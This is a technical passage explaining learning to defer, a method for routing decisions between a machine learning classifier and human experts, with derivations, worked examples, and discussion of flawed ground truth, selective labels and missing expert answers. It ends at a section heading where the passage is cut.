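# Learning to defer when the human expert breaks the model's assumptions

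## What a deferral rule assumes about the expert

Learning to defer is a machine learning technique for dividing decisions between a model and a human expert. From past cases, the system learns to predict the answer to a new case and to judge whether its own answer or the expert's is more likely to be right. It then either answers the case or passes it to the expert. Researchers have tried the technique on chest X-rays, social media posts that may contain hate speech, and suspected payment fraud. The survey *AI, Meet Human* (2024) gives the example of content moderation, where the model handles the posts it classifies reliably and human moderators handle those whose meaning depends on satire or context.

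A learning-to-defer system has three parts. The classifier predicts an answer from a fixed set of classes, such as "fraud" and "legitimate". The deferral rule, which many papers call the rejector, picks the routed cases, which are the ones that go to the expert. The expert, perhaps a radiologist or a moderator, answers them. Coverage is the share of cases the classifier answers, and system accuracy is the share of all cases answered correctly, whether by the classifier or the expert.

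An older approach, selective prediction, withholds a model's prediction when it is likely to be wrong and leaves the case to a person. C. K. Chow was working on classifiers of this kind in 1957. The weakness of the approach is that it accounts for the model's errors but not the person's. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) made this objection in *Predict Responsibly* and introduced learning to defer as the remedy. They imagine a model that detects melanoma but does badly on tumours without pigment. Selective prediction would hand those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at spotting them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer, and the doctor's time is better spent on illnesses they know well.

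Madras and colleagues also proved that selective prediction is the special case of their method in which the expert's expected error is the same on every input. Learning to defer therefore improves on selective prediction only by using differences in the expert's accuracy across inputs. If the system gets those differences wrong, learning to defer has no advantage and can do harm.

### The system loss and the ideal rule

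For a case with input $x$ (a scan, a post, the record of a payment), let $y$ be the ground truth, meaning the answer that counts as correct when someone scores the classifier or the expert. Let $m$ be the expert's answer. The classifier is a function $h$ that turns $x$ into an answer $h(x)$. The deferral rule is a function $r$ with two values: $r(x)=0$ leaves the case with the classifier, and $r(x)=1$ sends it to the expert. The system loss is then

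$$L(h,r)=\mathbb{E}\big[(1-r(x))\,\mathbb{1}[h(x)\neq y]+r(x)\,\mathbb{1}[m\neq y]\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all cases. Only one of the two terms counts for each case, depending on who answers. The loss is therefore the share of cases the system gets wrong, and system accuracy is $1-L$. Mozannar and Sontag wrote the loss in this form in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), and Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick still start from it in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026).

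The best possible deferral rule follows in a few lines. Take a single input $x$. If the classifier answers with class $k$, the chance of an error is $1-P(y=k\mid x)$, which is smallest for the most probable class, so the best the classifier can do is $1-\max_k P(y=k\mid x)$. If the expert answers, the chance of an error is $1-P(m=y\mid x)$. The choice at one input puts no restriction on the choice at any other, so picking the smaller error at every input also gives the smallest average. The ideal rule is to defer exactly when

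$$P(m=y\mid x)\;\geq\;\max_k P(y=k\mid x).$$

The rule sends a case to the expert when the expert's chance of being right on that input is at least as high as the probability of the most likely class. In a tie, both choices have the same expected loss, and by convention the case goes to the expert.

The rule depends on whether the expert is more likely than the classifier to be right on a given input. If the most likely class has a probability of 60% and the expert would be right 55% of the time, the input should stay with the classifier. If those figures are 90% and 95%, the input should go to the expert. An expert can outperform even a perfect classifier because the expert may know things that $x$ leaves out. Both probabilities are true frequencies, which a real system can only estimate.

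The formula also assigns no penalty to using the expert's time and treats all errors as equally bad. Mozannar and Sontag's general version allows other penalties. For example, if consulting the expert carries a penalty $c(x)$, the system should defer only when the expert's advantage is at least $c(x)$. *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don’t Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) describes another common version, which sets a minimum coverage so that the expert never gets more than a chosen share of the cases.

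The system loss is hard to minimise directly because it counts errors, which gives a learning algorithm no smooth slope to follow. Mozannar and Sontag replaced it with a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss, that treats "defer" as one more class. Training raises the score of the true class and, whenever the expert's recorded answer was right, the score of "defer" as well. They proved that the functions that minimise this surrogate make the same decisions as the ideal rule.

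### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 cases arrive every day, 800 with clear evidence and 200 with unclear evidence. The classifier is slightly better than the expert on the clear cases and much worse on the unclear ones.

| | Cases | Classifier right | Expert right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 800 | 776 (97%) | 760 (95%) |
| Unclear | 200 | 140 (70%) | 170 (85%) |
| All | 1,000 | 916 | 930 |

The ideal rule leaves the clear cases with the classifier, which gets 97% of them right against the expert's 95%, and sends the unclear ones to the expert, who gets 85% right against the classifier's 70%. Coverage is 80%. The system gets 776 + 170 = 946 cases right a day, against 930 for the expert alone and 916 for the classifier alone. It gets 16 more clear cases right than the expert would and 30 more unclear cases right than the classifier would.

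Now suppose the expert does worse on the routed cases than the 85% measured beforehand. If the expert gets a share $p$ of them right, the system gets $776+200p$ cases right. At $p=77\%$ the total is 930, the same as the expert would get alone at the measured accuracy. At $p=70\%$ it is 916, which only matches the classifier, and below 70% the system gets fewer cases right than the classifier would alone.

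If the expert's accuracy on the routed cases falls by eight percentage points, to 77%, the system is no more accurate than the expert alone. It still spares the expert 800 cases a day, but a team that adopted it to reduce errors has gained nothing. A fall of fifteen points also wipes out the advantage over the classifier. The classifier's own accuracy stays at 97% and 70% throughout, so a team that monitors only the classifier won't notice the problem. Detecting it requires scoring the expert's answers on the routed cases.

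The loss contains one $m$ per case, regardless of the arrangement the expert works under, so it cannot represent an expert who is right 85% of the time when working alone and 77% of the time when answering routed cases.

### What the rule takes for granted

Nothing in the formulas is specific to people. Mou and colleagues remark that most existing methods "could just as well be applied to a black-box API", a program that returns answers over a network. Madras and colleagues had already described the decision-maker as a "fixed, unknown black-box", and Ruggieri and Pugnana treat the expert as already trained and impossible to change. This simplification is reasonable for deriving a rule, but when the expert is a person, it amounts to at least eight assumptions, most of them about the expert's chance of being right on a case routed to them.

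1. The ground truth is independent of the expert. If the expert or close colleagues wrote the labels, a high score may show only that they agree with one another.
2. The training data contain the expert's answer for every case. An organisation that already sends its hard cases to people has answers for those cases and none for the rest.
3. The input $x$ holds everything that bears on whether the expert will be right. Madras and colleagues, like Mozannar and Sontag, do let the expert know more than the model, but the deferral rule still works from $x$ alone and so treats two patients with identical scans alike, even if the doctor has examined only one of them.
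4. The expert is as accurate on routed cases as on the cases where someone measured the accuracy. In the worked example, a test on a random sample of the day's cases would give the expert 93%, eight points more than the expert achieves on the cases that the rule actually sends.
5. The expert's accuracy stays the same over time. People tire during a shift, and over months they gain skills or lose them.
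6. The expert is always available. Real experts go home, take leave and can read only so many cases a day, while the loss in its basic form would happily give one person all of them.
7. The system does not affect how the expert decides. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, found in a study with 226 participants that people who received a very lopsided mix of routed cases did worse on the more frequent class than people who received a balanced mix.
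8. Whoever the rule picks makes the final decision. In practice a person may have the authority to overrule the classifier on cases that the rule never routed, or a manager may overrule the expert.

Systems differ in how much they depend on each of the eight assumptions. A hospital that confirms its diagnoses by biopsy faces little risk if the first is false, and a firm with a large pool of interchangeable reviewers can mostly ignore the sixth.

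### Simulated experts and an early list of limits

The experiments that established the method were unlikely to expose such failures because most of their experts were programs. Madras and colleagues trained a second classifier to act as the decision-maker and gave it information that the main model lacked. One of their datasets, COMPAS, contains records of criminal defendants, and the task was to predict who would reoffend. In one scenario, they reversed the simulated decision-maker's answers with 30% probability for defendants below the average age, which made the decision-maker less accurate overall than the model. The best deferring systems still beat both the decision-maker and an ordinary classifier working alone, and they deferred relatively more cases from the group on which the decision-maker was reliable.

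Mozannar and Sontag's main simulated expert was cruder still. On a set of images in ten classes, it was perfect on some classes and guessed at random on the others. In another experiment they used human answers, but drew them from the pooled labels of about fifty crowd workers per image, which produces an average annotator and not any particular person. These results are good evidence that the algorithms can find out where an expert is strong, but they don't test assumptions five to seven, since a simulated expert of this kind never tires, goes on leave or reacts to the mix of cases it receives. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, explain that researchers kept using simulated experts because there are few large public datasets with answers from several experts, and collecting one is expensive.

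*Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) was an early criticism of these assumptions, written at Feedzai, a company that makes fraud-detection software. It aimed to identify what kept learning to defer out of practical use and to direct research towards systems that can learn from the data an organisation actually has, respect the capacity of its staff and adapt to a changing environment. The paper contains no experiments and bases its criticism on what the method requires. Most of its points follow directly from the loss and the way researchers train on it.

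Leitão and colleagues use the example of an online merchant that receives thousands of purchases a day. A model processes most of them, and fraud analysts review a small fraction, "e.g. 5%", consisting of the most difficult. At that rate, the analysts review 50 out of 1,000 purchases, and the other 950 have no analyst's answer, although the standard training method needs one for each. Guessing the missing answers from the 50 is risky because those are the purchases on which the model was least sure, not a random sample. Leitão and colleagues conclude that a merchant cannot simply upgrade an existing review process to learning to defer. Nor can a merchant who already uses the method retrain it on the data it produces, because the cases left to the classifier again lack a human answer.

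The ground truth is also incomplete. The merchant learns whether a purchase was fraudulent only if the purchase went through, a problem researchers call selective labels. As a result, nobody can score an analyst's decisions to decline in the way the loss requires.

Other assumptions on the list concern staffing. Under the basic loss, an analyst who is better than all colleagues on every kind of case receives every case, though it would make more sense to give that analyst the cases where the others are most likely to fail. If the whole team reviews the same purchases so that the system can learn each analyst's strengths, $n$ analysts get through only $1/n$ as many purchases as they would by dividing them up. Many versions of learning to defer also train the classifier and the deferral rule together and let the classifier perform poorly on the cases it will defer. This makes good use of a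 limited model as long as the expert is present. When the expert is absent, those cases go to a classifier that never learned to handle them. Its scores on them are also of no use as advice to an analyst.

Leitão and colleagues also raise fairness, since both the model and the analysts may be biased against some groups, and changing conditions, since fraudsters adapt to detection. They mention that analysts learn, revise their beliefs and respond to outside influences. They do not consider that the routing itself might change how well an analyst decides, a possibility Pesenti and colleagues tested four years later.

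They suggest training the classifier on all cases first and then fitting the deferral rule to it, so that the classifier stays usable on every case. Alves and colleagues, from the same company, built a system along these lines. It needs only one analyst's answer per training case and applies each analyst's workload limit when it assigns cases. They tested it on fraud alerts with teams of nine simulated analysts.

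## Deciding what counts as a right answer when experts wrote the labels

The system loss scores the classifier and the expert against the same ground truth, so a team needs a right answer for every case before training. For many tasks, experts wrote the only recorded answers, such as radiologists' readings in a hospital archive or moderators' verdicts in a moderation log.

Suppose a team uses its only expert's labels as the ground truth. The expert's answer $m$ then equals $y$ on every case, so $P(m=y\mid x)=1$ everywhere. No class can have a probability above 1, and ties go to the expert, so the ideal rule defers every case. On the 1,000 daily cases of the worked example, the team would measure 100% system accuracy at zero coverage. The expert would actually get 930 cases right, 16 fewer than the 946 the system reaches with an independent ground truth.

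Most teams collect several labels per case and take the majority vote. This helps, but the evaluation is still partly circular if the expert being evaluated also votes. Medical researchers call this incorporation bias, which occurs when the test being evaluated is part of the reference standard used to decide who has the disease. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that this bias leads to overestimates of accuracy.

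### What a vote on the panel does to the score

Take three annotators who answer a yes/no question. Each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. One of them disagrees with the majority only when the other two both give the opposite answer. If the annotator is right, both others must be wrong, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If the annotator is wrong, both others must be right, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The chance of disagreeing with the majority is therefore

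$$0.8\times0.04+0.2\times0.64=0.16.$$

The annotator agrees with the majority 84% of the time, four percentage points more than their real accuracy. For an annotator with accuracy $p$, the same steps give $1-p(1-p)$, which exceeds $p$ by $(1-p)^2$, so the inflation is larger when experts are less accurate. In the worked example, it would be 0.25 points on the clear cases and 2.25 points on the unclear ones.

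The deferral rule compares the expert with the classifier, but when the label is a panel's majority vote and the expert sits on the panel, only the expert's answer helps decide the label. If three annotators each label a binary task with 80% accuracy and independent errors, their majority is right 89.6% of the time, and each annotator agrees with it on 84% of cases. A classifier that is also 80% accurate, with errors independent of theirs, agrees with the majority on 0.8 × 0.896 + 0.2 × 0.104, or about 74% of cases. Scoring against the majority therefore gives the expert a ten-point advantage over an equally accurate classifier.

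| Ground truth used for scoring | Expert (really 80%) | Classifier (really 80%) |
|---|---|---|
| The real answer | 80% | 80% |
| The expert's own label | 100% | 68% |
| Majority of three, including the expert | 84% | 74% |
| Majority of three other experts | 74% | 74% |

Experts' errors are unlikely to be independent, since experts learn from the same textbooks and look at the same blurred image. Suppose the three annotators all give the same answer on half of the cases and answer independently on the rest, with 80% accuracy on both halves. Each then agrees with the majority on 92% of cases, and the gap between that score and their actual accuracy grows from four points to twelve. If they share every answer, each scores 100%, as a single expert would when scored against their own labels.

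Shared errors can also reverse the deferral rule. Suppose three experts with the accuracies of the worked example label the clear cases, sharing one answer on a fifth of them and answering independently on the rest. Scored against their majority, the expert gets 96.2% and the classifier 95.5%, although their true accuracies are 95% and 97%. A rule trained on these labels sends the 800 clear cases to the expert along with the unclear ones, and the day's total of correct answers falls from 946 to 930. Sharing answers on about 12% of the clear cases is enough to make the expert outscore the classifier. This calculation assumes that the classifier's errors are independent of the experts'. A classifier trained on the same experts' labels will copy some of their mistakes, which will then be scored as correct.

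*Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) examined 44 studies of AI that looks for inflammation around the tips of tooth roots. In 34 of them, the label was a reading of the same image the model saw, or its origin was unclear. One commercial product found 92.3% of lesions when judged against dentists' consensus on the same image, and 47.9% when judged against a separate three-dimensional scan. The two evaluations may also have differed in other ways, but single X-rays do miss most of these lesions. In a study of human cadavers, one digital X-ray view revealed 27% of the lesions that tissue examination confirmed. Dentists who read only the X-ray will mostly miss the lesions it doesn't show.

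### Deferral studies that rely on such labels

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, used wildlife photographs from motion-triggered cameras and took the consensus of volunteers as the ground truth. They report an accuracy of 0.961 for an individual person, 0.972 for their models and 1.0 for the consensus, which is perfect by definition because it is the ground truth. One of their example images shows animals far off on the horizon. If most volunteers miss animals like these, the correct label will be "empty", and a person who spots them will be marked wrong.

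*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026), a study of tired experts, takes the majority vote of three pathologists as the truth for one set of images and of eight annotators for another. It then simulates an expert who gives the majority answer with some probability and otherwise picks a wrong class at random. The simulated expert therefore never shares a mistake with the panel, as a fourth pathologist might. The original test set for the pathology images contained only those on which all the pathologists agreed. This makes the labels more reliable but leaves out the disputed images that a deferral rule is meant to handle.

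*Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) openly assumes that human predictions provide perfect labels, which is tolerable because it studies limited human capacity. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) largely avoids scoring experts against their own labels. Its experts are drawn from about 2,700 crowd workers who annotated the test images of CIFAR-10, a standard image collection that already had labels. One method in that comparison ended up deferring every image and was about 95% accurate, so total deferral did not earn a perfect score.

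### When the decision hides the outcome

Outcomes that arrive later, such as whether a loan is repaid, contain no expert's opinion, but the expert's decision often determines whether anyone sees them. This causes the selective labels in the online merchant's fraud records. It also causes them in bail decisions, because if a judge denies bail, the court never learns whether the defendant would have been rearrested.

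In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls consulting for a microlending company. When the model disagreed with a loan officer about an applicant, the repayment record showed who was right only if the officer had approved the loan. Applicants the officer had rejected had no loan to repay.

This distorts the expert's measured skill. If a merchant trains a model only on payments with known outcomes, it uses only payments that its analysts judged "legitimate" and let through. The data therefore include the frauds the analysts missed, but not the frauds they caught or the honest customers they turned away.

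D'Amour explains results by Ben-Michael and colleagues on how much can still be learned despite the missing outcomes. Suppose loan officers rejected 60 of 1,000 applicants whom the model would have approved, and both kinds of error cost the same. Those cases make the model six points worse than the officers if all 60 would have defaulted, and six points better if all 60 would have repaid. Without further assumptions, one set of officers' records can't narrow that range. A randomised trial that gives AI advice to some officers and not others identifies the difference in accuracy between the two groups exactly. This requires that an outcome depend only on the decision and not on how someone reached it. For a model deciding alone, the trial only narrows the range.

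A deferral system can also produce selective labels itself. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), the system learns the accuracies it needs from human feedback that arrives late and only for the cases it deferred.

### What the remedies cost

Later outcomes take time to observe, and even an outcome observed for everybody may measure the wrong thing. A proxy label is a recorded quantity that stands in for the one the expert cares about. Some health programmes have used the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for medical need. In the United States, care for Black patients often costs less than care for white patients with similar needs, so a doctor who judges need correctly would seem inaccurate when measured against cost. A deferral rule trained on cost would then send that doctor fewer cases.

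Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, use causal diagrams to work out which distortions a given task can suffer. The main question is whether the decision influences the outcome. If it doesn't, as when someone counts the objects in a picture, the only one of their five distortions to worry about is error in the label itself. If it does, there are four more:

- The decision may change the outcome it was meant to predict, as a treatment does.
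- Outcomes may be missing, which is the selective labels problem.
- Past decisions may have left some groups over- or under-represented in the data.
- Unrecorded facts may have influenced both the decision and the outcome.

Guerdan and colleagues list the method of Madras and colleagues among those that treat the proxy and the real target as identical. The remedy Guerdan and colleagues propose requires assumptions, because nobody observes the real target and no held-out test can confirm how the proxy relates to it. One indirect check is to train a model on one outcome and see whether its predictions also track other outcomes that specialists consider relevant.

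Adjudication by an independent panel is labour-intensive. *Ex Machina* (2016) used one group of annotators to set the truth about personal attacks in Wikipedia comments and scored a separate group against it. Its comparison set had 8,000 comments with 20 labels each, or 160,000 labels. Checking only a sample takes less work. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, an independent expert relabelled 120 items without seeing the crowd's answers. The expert agreed with the crowd majority on 88.3% of them, and on 96.3% of those where the crowd was unanimous.

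Excluding the person under evaluation can also make the panel worse. *METRIC (MREnterography or ulTRasound in Crohn's disease)*, the protocol for a study of bowel scans, warns that a panel that sees the scans under test may inflate their accuracy, while a panel that doesn't may misdiagnose patients. The panel could judge first without the scans and then with them, but the protocol rejects this compromise as too demanding of time and staff at that scale. Even a panel that excludes the scored expert may make the same errors as that expert. Suppose an expert who is 80% accurate and a separate panel of three equally accurate colleagues all give the same answer on half of the cases and err independently on the rest. The expert then scores about 87% against the panel's majority vote.

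Leave-one-out scoring needs no new labels where several people have already labelled each case. *HREF* (2024), a benchmark for language models, compares each of four annotators with the most common answer of the other three and averages the results. If errors are independent, this understates accuracy, as the last row of the table shows. Scoring the classifier against the same groups of three lowers its score in the same way, so the comparison still ranks people and classifier correctly but shows a smaller gap between them. That ranking may not hold if the two are scored against different references. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that language models generally agree more closely with a human majority vote than with individual human coders, though the models' answers are the same in both comparisons.

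When experts agree, their decisions can help determine the label. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) proposed this for selective labels. If experts always reject a certain kind of case, no outcomes exist for it and reweighting the remaining data cannot help, but the unanimous rejection is informative. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) turned the idea into a procedure for records with only one expert per case. The procedure trains a model to predict the experts' decisions and selects the cases where the model is nearly certain, for example above 95%. It then drops from this group any case where the certainty depends on one or a few experts. The cases left in the group take the experts' decision as their label, and all others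 take the recorded outcome.

They tested the procedure on 46,544 calls to a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where the recorded outcome was whether a child was later placed outside the home. Their model predicted placement about as well as one trained on placement alone, and it was considerably better at giving high rankings to families whom investigators found to need services. The deferral method of Madras and colleagues predicted placement about as well but was significantly worse at ranking those families highly.

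Treating expert agreement as the right answer assumes that experts who agree are correct, which nobody can test from the records. In a simulation with emergency patients where every expert turned away all women, the model that relied on this assumption had a ranking score of 0.60, compared with 0.80 for a model trained on outcomes alone. On this scale, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2021), in *Human-AI Collaboration with Bandit Feedback*, replace right answers with rewards. Their data record what a person did in each past case, $a_i$, and the reward that followed, $r_i$. The system chooses the probability $d(x_i)$ of routing a case to a person so as to maximise

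$$\sum_i d(x_i)\big(r_i-C(x_i)\big)+\big(1-d(x_i)\big)\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\hat\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i)}\,r_i.$$

Here $C$ is the cost of the person's time, $\pi$ is the algorithm's probability of taking the recorded action, and $\hat\pi_0$ is the estimated probability that the person would take it. The fraction reweights past records. If analysts approved a kind of payment 80% of the time and the algorithm would always approve it, each approved payment counts 1.25 times. If they approved it 5% of the time, each counts 20 times, and a few records dominate the estimate. If they never approved it, there are no approved payments to reweight.

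The method also assumes that no unrecorded fact influenced both the decision and the reward. On a text dataset with real crowd workers, when no points were deducted for human decisions, the workers alone earned 250 points, the algorithm alone 231, and a system that chose among individual workers 270. When 0.3 points were deducted per human decision, its advantage disappeared. Gao and colleagues generated the rewards from existing dataset labels, so the experiment shows that the optimisation works but doesn't test it on the consequences of real decisions. Someone must also set the rewards. In the fraud version that Leitão and colleagues describe, a declined purchase earns zero whether the customer was a thief or honest, so the harm to honest customers isn't counted.

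### Tracing the truth behind a reported accuracy

An auditor checking a figure such as "94% system accuracy" can start the way Alkhattab and Bokhary did. They read each study's methods, categorized the source of its labels and copied out the sentence that justified their choice of category. When they couldn't tell where the labels came from, they grouped the study with those that had no independent reference. Good documentation makes this quicker. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* recommends that datasets state how their labels came about, who decided on them and where proxies carry a high risk of bias.

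A human score of exactly 100% usually means that the person or panel being scored wrote the ground truth. If the individual votes were kept, the auditor can rescore each expert and the classifier against panels that leave that expert out. If an expert's lead over the classifier then disappears, it probably existed because the expert's own vote helped set the labels.

For labels that come from outcomes, the auditor should count the cases with no recorded outcome and recompute the accuracy twice, once counting them all as correct and once as wrong. If the two results are far apart, the reported accuracy depends mostly on how the team handled the missing outcomes. Guerdan and colleagues also recommend the Oracle Test, a thought experiment in which one asks what concerns would remain if a model predicted the label perfectly. If predicting care costs perfectly would still leave sick patients untreated,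 the label is a poor proxy.

None of these checks will find a mistake that all the experts share. To find one, the auditor needs to check a sample of cases, including some on which the experts agreed, against a source that doesn't depend on their judgement, such as a tissue test or a confirmed chargeback.

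## Learning what the expert is good at from few or selected answers

Once a team trusts its ground-truth labels, it has to find out how often the expert's answers match them on each kind of case. The standard training method needs the expert's answer to every training case, which few organisations have. A hospital might have 50,000 labelled scans but a new radiologist's readings of only 100. A payment company might have analysts' verdicts only on the payments that its fraud model flagged.

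The hospital lacks answers because a radiologist's time is expensive, but it can still choose the 100 scans at random. The payment company lacks answers because an earlier system decided which payments a person would see. Nearly all published methods assume the hospital's situation, but any organisation that already sends its hard cases to people is in the payment company's situation.

### When guessing the missing answers works

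The usual remedy is imputation, which replaces missing answers with predicted ones. It has four steps:

1. Compare the expert's recorded answers with the ground truth and mark each one right or wrong.
2. Train a model to predict the mark from $x$.
3. Apply the model to the cases the expert never answered.
4. Train the classifier and the deferral rule on all the cases, treating predicted marks like real ones.

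Step 3 applies a pattern found in answered cases to unanswered ones, which is justified when the answered cases are chosen at random. If the expert answers 100 random cases from a day in the worked example, about 80 will be clear and 20 unclear, and the expert's record on those 20 is a fair but rough guide to the other 180 unclear cases.

Suppose an earlier system used selective prediction and sent the expert only the 200 unclear cases. The expert was right on 85% of them, and the records contain no expert answers for the 800 clear cases. A model trained on these records will probably predict that the expert is about 85% accurate on the clear cases too. The expert's true accuracy there is 95%, but the mistake does no harm in this example because the classifier's accuracy is 97%, higher than both figures.

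It does harm if the clear cases are not all alike. Suppose 100 of them are of a kind on which the classifier is right 90% of the time and the expert 98%. (The averages stay at 97% and 95% if, on the other 700, the classifier is right 98% of the time and the expert about 94.6%.) The ideal rule would send those 100 cases to the expert as well, and the system would get 954 cases right a day instead of 946. But the model predicts 85% accuracy for the expert, which is less than 90%, so the cases stay with the classifier. The expert never answers any of them, so next month's training data have the same gap, and the underestimate can last as long as the system does. An overestimate would tend to correct itself, because the rule would send the cases to the expert and the expert's errors would appear in the records.

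This is the risk that Leitão and colleagues saw in guessing fraud analysts' missing answers. A difference in proportions alone is fairly harmless, because a model can still learn about clear cases from a sample that contains too few of them. What matters is two conditions. Write $s=1$ for a case that has an expert answer. Then imputation needs

$$P(s=1\mid x)>0\quad\text{and}\quad P(m=y\mid x,\,s=1)=P(m=y\mid x).$$

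The inequality means that every kind of case has some chance of getting an answer, and selective prediction violates it. The equation means that, among cases with the same $x$, the answered ones are no easier or harder for the expert than the rest. A supervisor can violate it by giving an analyst payments from a country the analyst knows well, if $x$ doesn't include the country. The analyst's answers then make them look more accurate than they would be on a randomly chosen payment.

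An auditor can check the inequality by training a model to predict from $x$ whether a case has an expert answer. If the model predicts almost no chance of an expert answer for some group of cases, any accuracy figure for that group is extrapolation. No such check exists for the equation because it concerns facts that nobody recorded.

### Imputing from a random sample

Mozannar and Sontag tried imputation on the 60,000 images of CIFAR-10. Their simulated expert, the average annotator described earlier, had answers only for the 10,000 test images. They randomly split these in half for training and testing, so the system had expert answers for 5,000 training images and none for the other 50,000. The expert was right on 95.22% of images overall, 91.0% of cats and 97.8% of horses.

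They compared three ways of using the 5,000 answers.

| Training method | System accuracy | Coverage | Classifier accuracy on the cases it kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impute the missing marks, then train on everything | 96.29% | 51.67% | 99.2% |
| Train on the ground truth, then fine-tune on the 5,000 answers | 96.03% | 60.81% | 98.11% |
| Estimate classifier and expert confidence separately and compare | 95.09% | 79.48% | 96.09% |

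Imputation beat the confidence method by 1.2 points and the expert alone by about 1.1. It beat fine-tuning by 0.26 points, about as much as results varied between trials, so the imputed marks themselves may have added little.

Hemmer, Thede and colleagues (2023) needed far fewer answers in *Learning to Defer with Limited Expert Predictions*. They first train an image model on the ground truth for all cases, which takes none of the expert's time. This model places similar images close together, so a small second model can learn from a few answers where the expert tends to be right. The second model also learns from unanswered images through FixMatch. If it is confident about a lightly altered copy of an image, its prediction becomes the training target for a heavily distorted copy. Finally, they give every unanswered case an artificial answer, which is the correct class if the second model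 predicts that the expert would be right and a random wrong class otherwise.

They tested this on simulated experts and on a radiologist's real readings of chest X-rays for airspace opacity, a clouding of the lung. With 12 readings, six per class, three learning-to-defer algorithms reached 98.8% to 99.1% of the system accuracy they had with a complete set of readings. The algorithms also beat the radiologist and the classifier, each working alone. Still, a shortfall of one percent can be large next to the gain from deferring. In the worked example, 98.9% of 946 correct answers is about 936, which cuts the lead over the expert alone from 16 to six.

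Hemmer and colleagues drew the answered images at random, with equal numbers from each class. The ground truth came from a panel of three radiologists whose individual readings are also in the dataset, so the radiologist they modelled may have helped to set it. They checked whether the artificial answers widened gaps in accuracy between groups of patients. The gap between men and women shrank for two algorithms and grew slightly for the third. The gap between age groups grew for all three, by 0.8 to 2.6 percentage points. They found no evidence that the answers systematically widened these gaps, but a team with older patients should probably check for a wider age gap.

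Both methods predict a plain "right" or "wrong" for each unanswered case, which can lead to poor routing when the expert's errors are partly random. In the worked example, the expert is more likely to be right than wrong on every kind of case, so a good yes-or-no model will predict "right" for all 1,000. Training then treats the expert as perfect, and the rule sends every case to the expert, including the 800 clear cases on which the classifier is better. The system gets 930 cases right instead of 946. Real answers for a tenth of the cases don't fix this, because the expert's apparent accuracy on the clear cases is then 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 100% = 99.5%, still above the classifier's 97%. The remedy is to train on the predicted probability, so that a clear case counts as 95% right. Simulated experts who are perfect on some classes and hopeless on others can't reveal the problem, because their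 errors are predictable.

### Missing answers from a whole team

With several experts, the gaps multiply, because each person has usually answered only a fraction of the cases. Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025), in *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*, treat each missing answer as a hidden variable, a quantity with an unknown value to which the model assigns probabilities. Their method, expectation-maximisation, alternates between two steps:

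- In the expectation step, it uses the current model of each expert to calculate how probable every possible missing answer is. It also calculates how probable it is that each expert, or the classifier, is the one to choose for the case.
- In the maximisation step, it retrains the expert models, the classifier and the deferral rule on the recorded answers and those probabilities.

An uncertain guess enters training as probabilities, such as 60% and 40%, and the next round can revise it. Hemmer and colleagues' method fills in the missing answers before it trains deferral, so it doesn't correct early mistakes. Between guessing and training, Nguyen and colleagues' method can also adjust the choice probabilities to keep each expert's share of the cases within set limits.

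They deleted 30%, 50% or 70% of each expert's answers at random. They scored each system by the area under its curve of accuracy against coverage, with 100 as the maximum. On CIFAR-100, a harder image collection, with two simulated experts, the score was 75.38 with complete answers. With 70% of the answers missing, their method scored 71.19 and imputation with FixMatch scored 66.52. The lead was smaller on pathology images with two real annotators, where, with 70% missing, their method scored 88.41 and the best alternative 87.11.

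On images of mouse bone with eight annotators, the score with complete answers was 79.58, yet even the simplest baseline scored 81.31 after Nguyen and colleagues deleted 70% of the answers. They explain that the annotators' accuracy differed between the training and test images. With complete answers the baseline preferred one annotator, and with most answers missing it preferred another, who was more accurate on the test images. Leads of one or two points on this dataset are therefore weak evidence that a method is better.

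On the pathology images, with three experts and a coverage of 25%, sharing the work equally lowered system accuracy only slightly, from 97.42% to 96.35%. Each expert received about a quarter of the cases, whereas without the workload limit the most accurate expert received 46%. However, the method needs a separate model for each expert, so memory use and training time grow with the size of the team.

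*Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen, 2025) uses one model for all experts. Given a new image and a small set of one expert's past decisions with the correct answers, the model predicts whether that expert would be right. Because the model is shared, experts with similar strengths contribute to each other's estimates, and the system can handle an expert who joins later. The predictions serve as pseudo-labels, which stand in for real answers when the deferral system is trained.

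Their ten experts were programs that were always right on eight of CIFAR-10's ten classes and always wrong on the other two. With 100 answers per expert, the system was about 89% accurate, against 76.3% for the classifier alone and 82% for the average expert. The classifier was deliberately weak so that deferring could help. When the experts were right on only two classes, the two main versions of the system were 0.9 and 3.6 points less accurate than the classifier alone.

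Ramgolam and colleagues assume that someone can pick a few cases for each expert to answer, and they warn that these answers must be "clean", meaning that the expert is consistently right or consistently wrong on any given kind of input. A person who gets 85% of unclear cases right doesn't meet this condition, and a handful of unlucky answers would distort the estimate of their skill.

### Choosing which answers to buy

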